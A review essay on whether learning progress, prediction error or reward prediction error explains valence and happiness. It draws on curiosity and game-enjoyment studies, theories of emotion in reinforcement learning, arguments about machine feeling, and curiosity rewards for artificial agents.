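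Novelty affected which character players chose next much more than expected progress did. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, while the same advantage in expected progress multiplied them by 1.27. The effect of novelty shrank as the game went on. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) had earlier offered adults 64 games and found that the progress players reported was unrelated to what they chose next. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at reporting their own progress, so they calculated it from the guesses instead.

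The study's measure of expected progress doesn't separate learning from chance. It is the player's latest error minus the error they expect next time. Suppose a player expects to miss a character by 10 centimetres, but has just missed it by 25 because it happened to hide far from its usual spot. Their expected progress is 15, although they have nothing new to learn about where the character hides. The next error will probably be smaller because the last one was unusually large. Comparing errors only within one character rules out false progress from switching to an easier character, but not from chance. So the study shows that falling error guides people's choices, but not how much of the fall came from learning.

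The same difficulty is more obvious in children. For *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues recruited 102 Dutch children around their fourth birthday and analysed the 87 who played enough with every character. The children played much the same game on a large touchscreen, for about four minutes on average. As a group, they did not get better at finding the characters. Yet they were more likely to choose a character that was more novel (odds multiplied by 1.34) or from which they could expect more progress (1.42, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.99). The size of the expected error made no clear difference. Since the children weren't learning as a group, some of the "progress" they followed was probably ordinary fluctuation in their errors.

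Children whose errors fell over the game tended to stay when their progress was high, as adults did, but children whose errors did not fall were more likely to leave when their progress was high. The second group also preferred to stay with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues suggest that some children were trying to improve while others were looking for events that broke their expectations. They note that staying with familiar characters could have caused poor performance or resulted from it. They did not preregister the analysis, and the effect was close to the threshold for significance, so a replication would be valuable.

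The nearest thing to one, *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. In it, 70 current or recent university students played a longer version with four animals in each of three settings. Progress again influenced when they left an animal. Students whose parents rated them low on insistence on sameness, a trait that includes dislike of change, relied on progress early in their time with an animal, while those rated high relied on it later. When choosing the next animal, all the students preferred novelty, but expected progress made a difference only among the 26 who rated themselves higher on the trait. When the researchers divided the students by their parents' ratings instead, expected progress made no clear difference in either group. The researchers also dropped the data from every setting that followed a student's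 report of being bored. This removed some of the data for 44 of the 70 students, so the findings apply only to people who were still interested.

Novelty is the main rival to learning progress as an explanation of people's choices. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) compared models of people searching an unfamiliar environment for states that paid money. Each model added an internal reward for novelty, surprise or information, and the novelty model matched people's behaviour best. A reward for information is similar to one for learning progress, since both depend on how much a learner's beliefs about the world change. Ten and colleagues had controlled for how familiar each family was, and learning progress still helped to explain people's choices. Whether novelty or progress matters more may depend on the task. In the monster game, players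 had met all four families before they had any choice, so there was less novelty to seek.

### Curiosity and the decision to find out

People's choices about learning are an unreliable guide to their feelings about it. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, ran three experiments with 419 people, fixing the analysis plans in advance. In the first, 82 students saw trivia questions and learned that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer. They rated their curiosity at 3.53 out of 7 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60. The later experiments let people decide whether to do the work. The effort required affected whether they chose to find out the answer, but still had no detectable effect on how curious they felt.

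Curiosity is a wish to know something, which isn't the same as enjoying learning it. The experiments show that having to give something up for an answer can change what people do about a question without changing how they feel about it. So someone who stays with an activity longer isn't necessarily enjoying it more.

### Enjoyment in video games

Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, looked for signs of learning progress in people's ratings of video games. They used about 262,000 levels and 1.8 million votes from three games in which players build levels for one another: a puzzle game, a racing game and the platform game *Super Mario Maker*. Players learn little from a level that is too easy and may learn nothing from one that is too hard, so the theory predicts that they will prefer levels of medium difficulty, which they did in all three games.

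Other theories predict the same preference. *The Curious U* (2025), a review of such theories, describes one from the 1950s in which motivation is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of success. This product peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50% and falls to 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%. A person who follows this rule will prefer medium difficulty even if they never learn anything. Since Brändle and colleagues had no record of how individual players improved, we can't use the ratings to tell this explanation apart from learning progress.

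Players of the Mario levels also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones, perhaps because they enjoy finishing a level. And they gave the best ratings to levels whose difficulty, judged by how many players finished them, matched the category the creator had chosen. This second finding counts somewhat against the comparative theories of Van de Cruys and of Kiverstein and colleagues, which predict that a level that turns out easier than expected should be a pleasant surprise, because the player's errors fall faster than expected. The theories could still explain it, since a level that is much too easy may leave a player with hardly any errors to reduce.

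Brändle and colleagues followed this up with two experiments, in which people received a flat three dollars for ten minutes. In the first, 98 people guessed the next number from a series of machines and could move on any time after three guesses. Some machines produced almost the same number every time, and others were nearly random. In the second, 44 people uncovered tiles on a series of grids. A tile's value predicted its neighbours' values well on smooth grids and hardly at all on rough ones.

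In the number game, people changed their guesses less and less the longer they stayed with a machine, which suggests that they were learning. But the researchers did not test whether each person stayed longer while their own guesses were improving. Instead, they simulated an ideal learner and checked whether people stayed longest where it would keep learning longest. People stayed longest at middling levels of difficulty, but these were easier than the levels where the simulated learner kept learning longest. When a machine's numbers had a variance of 10 or 100, the simulated learner kept revising its estimate for several guesses, but people stayed longest when the variance was 1, where it learned nearly everything from the first number. On the grids, the simulated learner kept improving longest at a smoothness of 2 or 4, while people stayed longest at 8. The result for the machines depends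 on how much variance a person expects beforehand, which the researchers had to assume. Still, both differences are what one would expect if people also like getting things right.

Success had a separate effect in the second experiment. Some grids had higher numbers on their tiles, though the points did not accumulate and earned no money. People opened about 8% more tiles for each increase of one standard deviation in a grid's values. The experiments measured how long people stayed, and Brändle and colleagues accept that this may reflect wanting to continue more than liking the activity. The game ratings are closer to a measure of liking, but they have no accompanying measure of progress, even a simulated one.

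Brändle and colleagues also cite a preregistered 2023 experiment in which Cutting and colleagues used artificial intelligence to keep adjusting a game's difficulty, which prevented players from feeling that they were getting better. The balance between difficulty and skill then had no detectable effect on enjoyment. Brändle and colleagues take this as a sign that people like moderate difficulty because it usually brings progress. That is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of an effect. A more direct test would give players different amounts of progress at the same rate of success.

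### Happiness after surprising wins

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 volunteers bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars and rated their current happiness every three or four races. Before each race, they saw how many points each car would earn them if it won. The points were unrelated to the car's chance of winning, which they had to learn from experience. In one version of the task, the better car won 80% of the time throughout. In the other, the two cars' chances of winning swapped every 20 races.

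This design separates two errors that usually go together. The probability prediction error is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the person's estimated chance of winning. It helps them work out which car is better. The reward prediction error also depends on the number of points, which doesn't help predict future races. A model based on past probability errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 44% in the changing one. The same model with reward errors explained 38% and 39%.

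So happiness followed the error that people needed for learning, but that error is very different from learning progress. The table shows four kinds of race. The last column gives each race's immediate effect on happiness, in standard deviations of a person's happiness ratings. It uses the average weights that Blain and Rutledge estimated for the stable version, in a fuller model that also includes the estimated chance of winning.

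| Estimated chance of winning | Result | Probability error | Size of error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Win | +0.2 | 0.2 | +0.49 |
| 80% | Loss | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.83 |
| 20% | Win | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.83 |
| 20% | Loss | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.49 |

People are happiest after an unexpected win, which produces one of the two largest errors. If the previous race went as expected, the size of the error has just jumped from 0.2 to 0.8, which should feel unpleasant on the simplest version of the theory that falling error feels good. Joffily and Coricelli could answer, as they do about a friend's surprise visit, that the win fulfils a higher-level expectation of doing well. But then that expectation would explain the happiness, and the errors about the cars would explain very little of it.

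Happiness also did not follow the amount people learned. In the changing version, people revised their estimates about three times as much after an error of a given size, but the same error affected their happiness slightly less. The happiness ratings of people who revised their estimates more were also no more sensitive to errors.

An even simpler model, which counts only recent wins and losses, did almost as well as the fuller one. It explained 57% of the variation in the stable version, where the fuller model explained 58%, and 63% in the changing version, where the fuller model explained 62%. Formal comparison favoured the fuller model in the stable version and neither model in the changing one. Much of what looks like an effect of learning could therefore be the pleasure of winning.

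The experiment also gives another example of a mismatch between what people choose and how they feel. The points on offer strongly influenced which car people chose, and many bet on the less likely winner when it was worth enough points. But the number of points they won explained little of how happy they were.

### Happiness without improvement

*A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* by Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021) used a task in which people could succeed at a skill without getting better at it. The study analysed data from 33 volunteers who played a game in a brain scanner. On each turn, a volunteer chose one of two boxes, which paid about 50 or 25 points on average, and then steered a cursor past four barriers to reach it. The points were converted into money. Hitting a barrier did not reduce their earnings, and all the volunteers said afterwards that they had understood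 this.

People were happier after the better-paying box than after the worse one, with average ratings of 63.8 and 59.5. They were also happier after a run without collisions than after a run with them, at 63.5 and 60.0. In a model that combined the two, money had about twice the weight of skilled performance, though the balance varied widely between people. The scans provided some support for the ratings, because people whose happiness depended more on skill than on money also showed a relatively stronger response to skill in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that responds to many kinds of reward.

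Before and during the game, the program adjusted the cursor's speed so that everyone had a clean run about 70% of the time. If players had improved, the program would have sped up the cursor, but neither its speed nor the effect of a clean run on happiness changed detectably between the two halves of the session. So people can enjoy doing something well even when it earns them nothing and they have stopped improving.

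A theory can explain that result if it treats learning progress as one of several sources of this kind of pleasure, but not if it treats it as the only source. Chew and colleagues also say that their design is unsuitable for studying the motivation to learn. The result doesn't refute the theories of falling error, because a collision is an error, and a clean run afterward reduces error even if the player hasn't become more skilled.

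### A stronger case for choice than for feeling

The evidence that learning progress influences people's choices is moderately good. It comes from adults and young children, from two different kinds of game, and from at least one analysis that separates progress from success. The effects are mostly small and vary between people, and novelty often has a larger effect than progress.

There is much less evidence that progress feels good. The hide-and-seek study of adults comes closest to measuring both progress and liking. Poli and colleagues asked players which character they had liked most and least. Players tended to prefer the character with medium scatter and movement, and to dislike the one with the most scatter, which they never got better at finding. This is consistent with people liking progress, but the disliked character was also the hardest to find, so players may just have disliked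 missing it.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking the happiness question from the car-racing task during the monster game. A player who has mastered the easiest family gets nearly every guess right and has nothing left to learn. In the third family, the same player might have recently improved from 50% right to 60%. If progress feels good in itself, the player should be happier in the third family than their success rate alone would predict. The researcher would also need to ask how much improvement the player expected, because on the comparative theories a player who expected a rise of 20 percentage points would be disappointed by a rise of 10.

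## Do reward-based theories of valence do better, and what do they say of machines?

Joffily and Coricelli propose that an experience feels bad while free energy (roughly, prediction error) is rising. Their theory has trouble explaining why an injection still hurts a patient who has had the same one every week for a year and knows when the needle will go in and how much it will hurt. As Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues point out in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020), an injection that the patient predicts well should cause little error, so the patient should feel neutral or even good.

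A patient in a doctor's office expects the needle, but Joffily and Coricelli could answer that it violates a higher-level expectation, as they do about the pedestrian and the cyclist. They would then have to add a standing expectation of never being injured, which Ransom and colleagues call "somewhat ad hoc".

Even with that addition, the theory gets the timing of pain wrong. Rises and falls in error cancel out, so the relief as the needle's pain fades should exactly make up for the pain. A toothache that holds steady for six hours should feel neutral after the first moment. The comparative theories do a little better, because they predict that someone who expects the pain to ease will feel bad while it doesn't. But that feeling should fade as the expectation adapts, and people can suffer from chronic pain for years after they stop expecting it to ease. The best reply is probably that aches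 throb and keep interrupting other activities, so error is never constant. On the plain version of the theory, though, those rises and falls would also cancel out.

Lasting contentment poses the same problem in reverse. Someone who spends an afternoon on a familiar beach may feel good for hours while very little changes. Van de Cruys attributes background well-being to a steady fall in error, but error can't fall steadily for long, because it can't go below zero. He also treats habits as a form of reward, but accepts that they usually bring no great pleasure.

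Sweetness is easier to explain. Sugar tastes good even to someone who knows exactly how it will taste, but Van de Cruys can say that it brings the body closer to a state it expects to be in. This explanation works well for a hungry person, though less well for someone who enjoys ice cream after a large meal.

Terrible news is harder to explain. Suppose a patient has had puzzling symptoms for months, and a test shows that the cause is a serious illness. The diagnosis explains the symptoms, so prediction error about them drops sharply, yet the patient feels dreadful. The theorist has to say that the diagnosis raises a larger error elsewhere, by violating the patient's expectation of staying healthy.

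### Can the body "expect" to be well?

Most of these replies rely on the idea that people expect to be well. Van de Cruys gives the best defence of it. An animal survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within certain limits, and bodies have evolved to keep them there. He treats those limits as expectations that the body inherits. Even bacteria have something similar. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium responds to the warmth partly by preparing for the low oxygen it will meet in the gut. He also argues that a predicted threat should be less bad than a surprise because a prepared body comes to less harm. That might explain why a warning helps, but it doesn't explain why the injection still hurts.

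An inherited expectation of this kind is unlike an ordinary one, because experience doesn't change it. After 52 weekly injections, a person who really expected never to feel a needle would have stopped expecting it. As Ransom and colleagues explain, predictive processing theorists equate the utility of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability:

$$U(o) = \ln p(o), \quad\text{so}\quad p(o) \propto e^{U(o)}$$

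If comfort has a utility of 0 and pain has a utility of −5, the patient "expects" comfort with a probability of 99.3% and pain with a probability of 0.7%, even if they are in pain every day. "Expects to be well" here means much the same as "wants to be well". A theorist can translate any preferences into probabilities this way, so no pattern of preferences could be evidence against the claim that people seek what they expect.

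That makes the claim about expectations unfalsifiable, but the theory of valence can still be tested because it also links feeling to the change in error. A researcher could fix the expectations in advance from physiology, then ask people how they feel while their error rises, falls and stays the same. The steady toothache is a rough version of that test, and the theory seems to fail it. Its defenders can protect it from refutation only by adding a new expectation after every counterexample.

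Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, object that properties of prediction error can't account for the evaluative side of feeling. They propose that a person feels good or bad when the brain judges what a situation means for the self, drawing on memories of similar episodes. Their formula for valence includes the valence of the remembered episode, so the explanation is partly circular. The rest of the formula depends on "intrinsic value", which the brain works out from the state of the body. Like reward-based theories, theirs takes this value as given.

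### The dog behind the fence

Ransom and colleagues also raise an objection about attention. Someone walks past the same house every day, and one morning a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking. From then on, the walker checks the fence every time, although the dog is hardly ever out. But in predictive processing, the brain attends to signals that it expects to be reliable, and the chance of seeing the dog is too low for the fence to count as a reliable sign of it.

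Joffily and Coricelli's theory doesn't help here, because it has an agent give more weight to what it sees next when free energy rises, and nothing raises the walker's free energy. The walker doesn't expect the dog and doesn't see it, and if their heart beats faster near the fence, they have come to expect that. The theory also seems to imply that good feelings reduce attention, but a 1% chance of winning $1,000 would make most people concentrate.

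A defender could turn to affective inference theory, on which valence depends on how fast a person expects error to fall. The walker imagines the dog, forecasts a sudden rise in error, and feels uneasy. That seems plausible, but the theorist has to explain why such an unlikely event counts for so much. Ransom and colleagues suggest using expected utility, which multiplies an outcome's probability by how good or bad it is. For example, a 2% chance of losing 500 matters as much as a certain loss of 10.

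In experiments, people keep noticing features that were once paired with a reward. But as Ransom and colleagues admit, earlier studies had not separated the effect of reward from that of expected reliability, so this objection rests mainly on examples. It is also an objection to predictive processing as a theory of everything the brain does, and someone could explain attention in terms of utility and still hold that falling prediction error feels good.

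### Happiness as reward prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from reward instead. They define an agent's happiness at each step as its reward prediction error, and they set aside whether the agent is conscious. They split the error into two parts, which they call payout and good news:

$$\delta = \underbrace{r - E[r]}_{\text{payout}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\big(V' - E[V']\big)}_{\text{good news}}$$

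Payout is the reward $r$ minus the reward the agent expected. Good news is the agent's new estimate of its future reward, $V'$, minus the estimate it expected. The discount on later rewards is $\gamma$.

In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before an announcement that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1, Mary expected no reward because she thought she would have to pay for it, and the announcement cuts the value of her future from 100 to 10. With a discount of 0.9, her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 100) = −80. The theory easily accounts for terrible news because it measures how good or bad the news is, regardless of how well it fits Mary's other beliefs.

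The theory does worse when people see a misfortune coming. If Mary had already been sure that the plane would crash, the announcement wouldn't change her expectations, and her happiness would be +1 because of the drink. Daswani and Leike accept this result, though few people would feel happy in her position. Similarly, the weekly injection produces no prediction error because the patient already lowered their estimate of the future when they learned about the treatment.

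Daswani and Leike can still say that the injection is unpleasant, because they equate pleasure with reward and happiness with the reward prediction error. The needle is then a negative reward that doesn't make the patient any less happy. This distinction is sensible for people but causes trouble for artificial agents. In a task that never ends, a designer can add 10 to every reward without changing which actions are best. Rewards of −1 and −2 become 9 and 8, and an agent that seemed constantly displeased now seems constantly pleased. Daswani and Leike give this as a reason for not defining happiness as reward. The reward prediction error is the same as before once the agent has adjusted its estimates.

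Lasting contentment is a problem for this theory too. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an average happiness of zero, since good and bad luck cancel out. They connect this with evidence that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. But they say their definition does not explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

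Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and rated their happiness while playing. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, while a model that just added up recent rewards reached 0.59. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made rewards and reward prediction errors almost the same. Blain and Rutledge's car-racing experiment separated the possibilities better. In that experiment, happiness followed errors about the chance of winning more closely than it followed reward prediction errors.

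Losses also hurt people more than equal gains please them. Neither family of theories predicts this, because both give equal rises and falls, whether in free energy or in reward, valences of the same size. When Daswani and Leike counted losses 1.7 times as heavily as gains, the average correlation rose to 0.60, but they took the factor of 1.7 from people's behaviour, not from the theory.

As with Joffily and Coricelli's valence, the agent does not try to maximise happiness here. An agent could make itself happy at every step by always underestimating its future. Suppose its rewards are never below 0, its discount is 0.9, and it fixes its estimate of every state at −20. Its happiness is then its reward plus 2, whatever it does. But the agent would have no reason to prefer one state to another, so it would not act sensibly.

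### Joy, fear and the pain of a needle

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) explains several emotions using the same quantity, the reward prediction error. In this theory, joy is a positive error and distress is a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that an agent produces by imagining what might happen. Disappointment comes when an outcome is worse than the agent hoped, and relief when the outcome is better than the agent feared.

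Broekens illustrates fear with his six-year-old son, who climbs rocks happily because he doesn't imagine falling. The boy's mother is frightened when he looks into a ravine, even though she is holding him and he is safer there than on the rocks. Fear requires only an imagined loss in Broekens's theory, while in Joffily and Coricelli's table it requires free energy to rise faster and faster. Broekens's theory also fits the order in which emotions appear in babies, who show distress in their first months and fear at about seven or eight months.

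Broekens also reports simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff. The fear signal was stronger when the agent had less control over its imagined actions, imagined more possible futures, or was closer to the edge. The results resemble human fear, but almost any theory in which fear depends on imagined harm would predict them.

Broekens explains the injection by denying that pain is an emotion. He treats pain, sweetness, hunger and cold as hardwired signals that contribute to the reward, and emotions as reactions to changes in how well things are going. A fully predicted pain can therefore be unpleasant without causing distress. This account fits the injection well, but it leaves the unpleasantness of pain unexplained. The theory also implies that an agent with nothing left to learn in a predictable world has no strong emotions, though Broekens allows that it may have moods and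 other feelings.

### Three numbers that could be valence

Some writers use "valence" for a signal closer to value than to reward or error. One such account treats the brain as a reinforcement learner in which every thought has a valence that determines whether the person keeps or drops it. If the thought of opening a window has positive valence, the person may get up and open it. If it has negative valence, the brain discards the thought and tries another. Valence in this sense differs from hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the moment is. Hedonic tone helps to train valence, so a person who enjoys a massage today will find the idea of another one appealing next week.

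The difference matters whenever someone does something unpleasant for a good reason. Suppose a person who is cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. Climbing the stairs has a reward of −1, being at the top with the sweater has a value of 10, and being at the bottom has a value of 8. With a discount of 0.9, the reward prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0. The climb is unpleasant because the reward is negative, the person is motivated to make it because the value is positive, and it makes them neither happier nor less happy because the error is zero.

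Hunger also gives us reason to distinguish motivation from pleasantness. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* considers the idea that hunger is unpleasant because it commands us to get more food. All hunger would contain that command, but hunger isn't always unpleasant. In brain research, too, there is evidence for the distinction. Bursts of dopamine closely track reward prediction errors, yet animals that have lost most of their dopamine still appear to like tasty food, although they no longer seek it. This counts against simply equating pleasure with reward prediction error.

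The reward-based theories therefore handle terrible news better than the error-dynamics theories do, and they can also accommodate sweetness and predicted pain. They accommodate the last two by taking rewards as given, so they do not explain what makes a reward feel good.

### Does learning require feeling?

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, goes further than Daswani and Leike, who leave consciousness aside, and Broekens, who thinks that current machines feel nothing. Berg identifies felt valence with "goal-relative prediction error", a signed measure of how an outcome compares with what a system was trying to achieve. His argument has five steps:

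1. A system that learns from experience must evaluate how its actions turned out, relative to its goals.
2. The evaluation must have a sign. If a network's loss, the number that measures how wrong its output was, is 0.3, that alone does not show which way to change the network.
3. Felt valence has the same structure and does the same job. It is positive or negative, comes in degrees, concerns goals and changes later behaviour.
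4. When two things share a structure and a causal role, and no observation separates them, the best explanation is that they are one thing, as scientists concluded about heat and the motion of molecules.
5. Training a neural network involves computing signed errors like these at every step, so training already produces experience.

He adds that this experience is probably mostly negative, because each training step is based on what the network got wrong, though he does not think training must involve suffering.

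The first step is reasonable for agents that act. The second step conflates two kinds of sign. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. For a network with a single weight $w$ and loss $(w-3)^2$, the gradient is $2(w-3)$.

| Weight | Loss | Gradient | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
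| 2 | 1 | −2 | Raises the weight |
| 4 | 1 | +2 | Lowers the weight |

The two networks are equally far from the goal, but their gradients have opposite signs. The sign shows which way to move the weight, and neither direction is worse than the other. A programmer could also store the weight as its negative, which would reverse the gradient's sign but leave the network's behaviour unchanged. If the sign were valence, this change would turn pain into pleasure. A large network also has billions of weights, and at every step some of their gradients are positive and others negative.

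The loss itself is a poor substitute because its sign is arbitrary. Here it is never negative, but if a programmer subtracted 5 from it, a loss of 1 would become −4 and training would proceed exactly as before. So learning by reducing a loss doesn't show that a network's experience would be bad. The change in the loss does have a meaningful sign, but the loss mostly falls in successful training, which would make the experience mostly positive.

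The argument works better for reinforcement learning, where a positive reward prediction error makes the agent more likely to repeat an action and a negative one makes it less likely. A very simple learner that changes its weights at random and keeps the changes that reduce its loss also has to distinguish better changes from worse ones. Both systems have the kind of sign that Berg needs, which a gradient alone does not provide.

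Berg's own account of valence also shifts between comparing an outcome with the agent's goal and comparing it with the agent's expectation. He says that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it will feel bad, because the penalty thwarts its goal. But his formula for learning from reward is the reward prediction error, which compares the outcome with the expectation. If the agent expects a penalty of 10 and then nothing more, it values its situation at −10, and the error when the penalty arrives is −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0, so the error can't account for the bad feeling.

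### What would separate the signal from the feeling?

For the fourth step, Berg relies on research suggesting that evaluation and feeling change together in the human brain. In one experiment with the painkiller remifentanil, the heat applied to people's skin and the dose of the drug stayed the same, but the drug's benefit doubled when people expected relief and disappeared when they expected more pain.

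This shows that expectations affect pain, but the effect is the opposite of what a simple reward-error theory predicts. Someone who expects a lot of relief should find the same sensation worse, because it falls further short of what they expected, yet they feel less pain. Berg, who cites evidence that expecting relief releases the brain's own opioids, could reply that this changes the signal the brain evaluates. That is plausible, but then the experiment doesn't show that the feeling is the error.

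Berg also argues that nobody can coherently describe a signed evaluation without feeling, because words like "better" and "worse" already describe a feeling. But he gives such a description himself when he discusses a thermostat. It detects that the room is two degrees below its setting and turns on the heating, and Berg says it feels nothing because it doesn't learn. So on his own view a sign and a goal are not enough for feeling, and he needs a separate argument that learning makes the difference. It isn't obvious why a thermostat should begin to feel the cold when an engineer adds a few lines of code that adjust its schedule.

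A functionalist, who thinks mental states are defined by what they do, can accept that a machine might feel and still reject Berg's conclusion. Reward prediction error meets most of Williams's conditions for functional valence, since it has a sign and a size, occurs at a particular time, and makes some actions more likely. But in an animal, pain also interrupts what the animal is doing, holds its attention and competes with its other needs. In much ordinary training, a separate program computes the error and adjusts the weights, and the network that chose the action never receives the error as an input. For a functionalist, an agent that monitors its own errors and immediately changes its plans when it detects them would be a much better candidate for valence.

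A sceptic doubts that any such role guarantees feeling, and might cite pain asymbolia. *3. Pain and pleasure* (2019), which summarises the account in the book *The Emotional Mind*, describes this as a condition in which people seem to feel pain but don't experience it as bad. It shows that a pain signal can occur without its badness, but Berg can reply that these people have also lost the evaluation, as his theory predicts. The sceptic needs a case in which someone evaluates an outcome and learns from it while feeling nothing. Some psychologists think unconscious emotional reactions are such cases, but others dispute whether they should be called that.

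Broekens has a different reason for doubt. He thinks emotions are grounded in a living body, so he attributes them to animals that learn from reward prediction errors but not to machines that do the same. He compares a learning program to a simulation of the weather, which doesn't make anything wet. But a program that simulates adding two numbers really does add them, and a learning agent really does make errors and change its behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether simulating emotion produces it.

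In one test Berg proposes, researchers would find and remove the part of a system that computes its goal-relative error. Berg predicts that the system should then stop learning and stop giving coherent reports of good and bad feelings. For a language model, the result would be hard to interpret. Developers can switch off the program that adjusts the model's weights, and the model will still write about feelings, because it learned to do so from human text. Berg could say that the model still learns within each conversation, but then researchers would have to remove that ability without damaging the model's ability to write about anything else.

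### One training run under three theories

The theories can disagree about whether the same event is good or bad. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to predict what it will see, and also earns points for moving parcels. At the conveyor belt, its predictions improve but it earns fewer points than it expected. It then goes to the loading bay, which is less predictable but where it earns more points. Finally, it moves to a quiet storeroom and stays there.

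For each stage, the table shows the plain rate, learning progress on the place where the stage began, and the reward error. For simplicity, the agent's estimate of later rewards stays fixed, so the reward error is the points it earned minus the points it expected.

| Stage | Error at start and end | Error when tested again on the starting place | Points expected and earned | Plain rate | Learning progress | Reward error |
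|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practises at the conveyor | 8, then 5 | 5 | 10, 5 | +3 | +3 | −5 |
| Moves to the loading bay | 5, then 9 | 4 | 6, 12 | −4 | +1 | +6 |
| Moves to the storeroom | 9, then 2 | 9 | 10, 8 | +7 | 0 | −2 |
| Stays in the storeroom | 2, then 2 | 2 | 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole run | 8, then 2 | | 34, 33 | +6 | +4 | −1 |

The move to the loading bay is the second-best stage by learning progress, the best by reward error and the worst by the plain rate. The whole run is good by the first two measures and slightly bad by the third. If Berg is right that learning from a loss is mostly negative, the prediction training would be unpleasant at every stage, even when the robot's predictions were improving.

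No measurement of the robot could show which column is its valence, if it has any. A researcher would have to find out which quantity valence follows in people and then argue that the same quantity plays the same role in the robot. So far, the human evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three quantities.

### After the weights are frozen

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. Suppose the robot's owner stops changing its weights at the end of the run and then sends it back to work.

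The robot can still have good and bad moments by the plain rate. Its error rises when it enters the loading bay and falls when it returns to the storeroom, even though its model stays the same. Free energy can also fall without any change to the robot's weights, when it improves its guess about what is in front of it.

A robot's learning progress depends on what counts as its model. If the model is only the weights, learning progress is zero once the weights stop changing. If the model includes a memory that the robot keeps updating, the model can still improve on the same kind of input.

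The reward prediction error can continue too, because computing an error doesn't require learning from it. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that reaches a state with a reward of 2 at every step. With a discount of 0.5, the state is worth 4, but the agent estimates its value at almost zero. While the agent keeps learning, its happiness shrinks to zero as its estimate approaches 4. If it stops learning while its estimate is still near zero, its happiness stays at about 2 while it remains there. By this definition, freezing an agent would make it permanently happy if it underestimated its situation and permanently unhappy if it overestimated it. This applies only to agents that still receive rewards and estimate values after release. Broekens ties emotions to changes in how an agent values its actions, so on his theory a frozen agent would lack even the functional counterpart of joy or distress,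 unless something else in it was still adjusting.

Berg holds that a system with fixed behaviour, like the thermostat, feels nothing. He makes an exception for systems that can learn without changing their weights. Large language models adapt to new information within a conversation, and some research suggests they do so by a process resembling gradient descent. If that process includes a signed evaluation, Berg's theory implies that the model has experiences while people use it. But the objection about signs also applies here, because an internal gradient could determine which way the model adjusts its predictions without anything going well or badly for the model.

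## How can an artificial agent be rewarded for learning?

A robot that learns to predict what it sees has no reason to seek out things to learn unless it is rewarded for learning. Engineers added this reward because other rewards can be rare. In a large maze, for example, an agent may get one point for reaching the exit and nothing anywhere else. If it moves at random, it may never reach the exit. A reward for learning gives it something to pursue before it finds the exit.

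The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began building such agents in 1990. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) recounts that he first rewarded them in proportion to their prediction error, assuming that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. That assumption fails where there is nothing to learn, so in 1991 he began to reward improvement in prediction instead. Researchers now use several kinds of curiosity reward, and the differences between them matter for any comparison with human feeling.

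### Six curiosity rewards

The table leaves out scaling factors.

| Reward | Formula | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$ | A gap between the prediction $\hat{x}$ and the observation $x$ |
| Error against a fixed random network | $\lVert g(x) - R(x) \rVert^2$ | An observation for which a trained network $g$ fails to copy the output of a random network $R$ that never changes |
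| Disagreement | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \hat{x}_k - \bar{x} \rVert^2$ | A spread among the predictions $\hat{x}_k$ of $K$ models around their average $\bar{x}$ |
| Information gain | $D_{KL}[p_{new} \,\Vert\, p_{old}]$ | An observation that changes the agent's beliefs from $p_{old}$ to $p_{new}$ |
| Learning progress | $E(m_{old}, x) - E(m_{new}, x)$ | A drop in error on the same kind of input after learning |
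| Compression progress | $C(m_{old}, h) - C(m_{new}, h)$ | Bits saved when a better model describes the same stored history $h$ |

Suppose an agent does nothing but toss a fair coin, recording heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. A reward for prediction error therefore continues indefinitely, while the other five rewards fall to zero. Once the agent has seen both faces often enough, its trained network matches the random network's output for each. Five models that start out predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a disagreement (variance) of 0.08, which falls to zero as they all move towards 0.5. The agent's beliefs about the coin stop changing, and no model can encode the tosses in fewer than one bit each on average.

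Information gain differs from learning progress because it measures how much an agent's beliefs change, whether or not its predictions get better. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and it is in fact fair. If the first toss comes up heads, the agent's belief that the coin is double-headed rises from 50% to 67%. The agent earns 0.08 bits of reward for this change, although it is now further from the truth.

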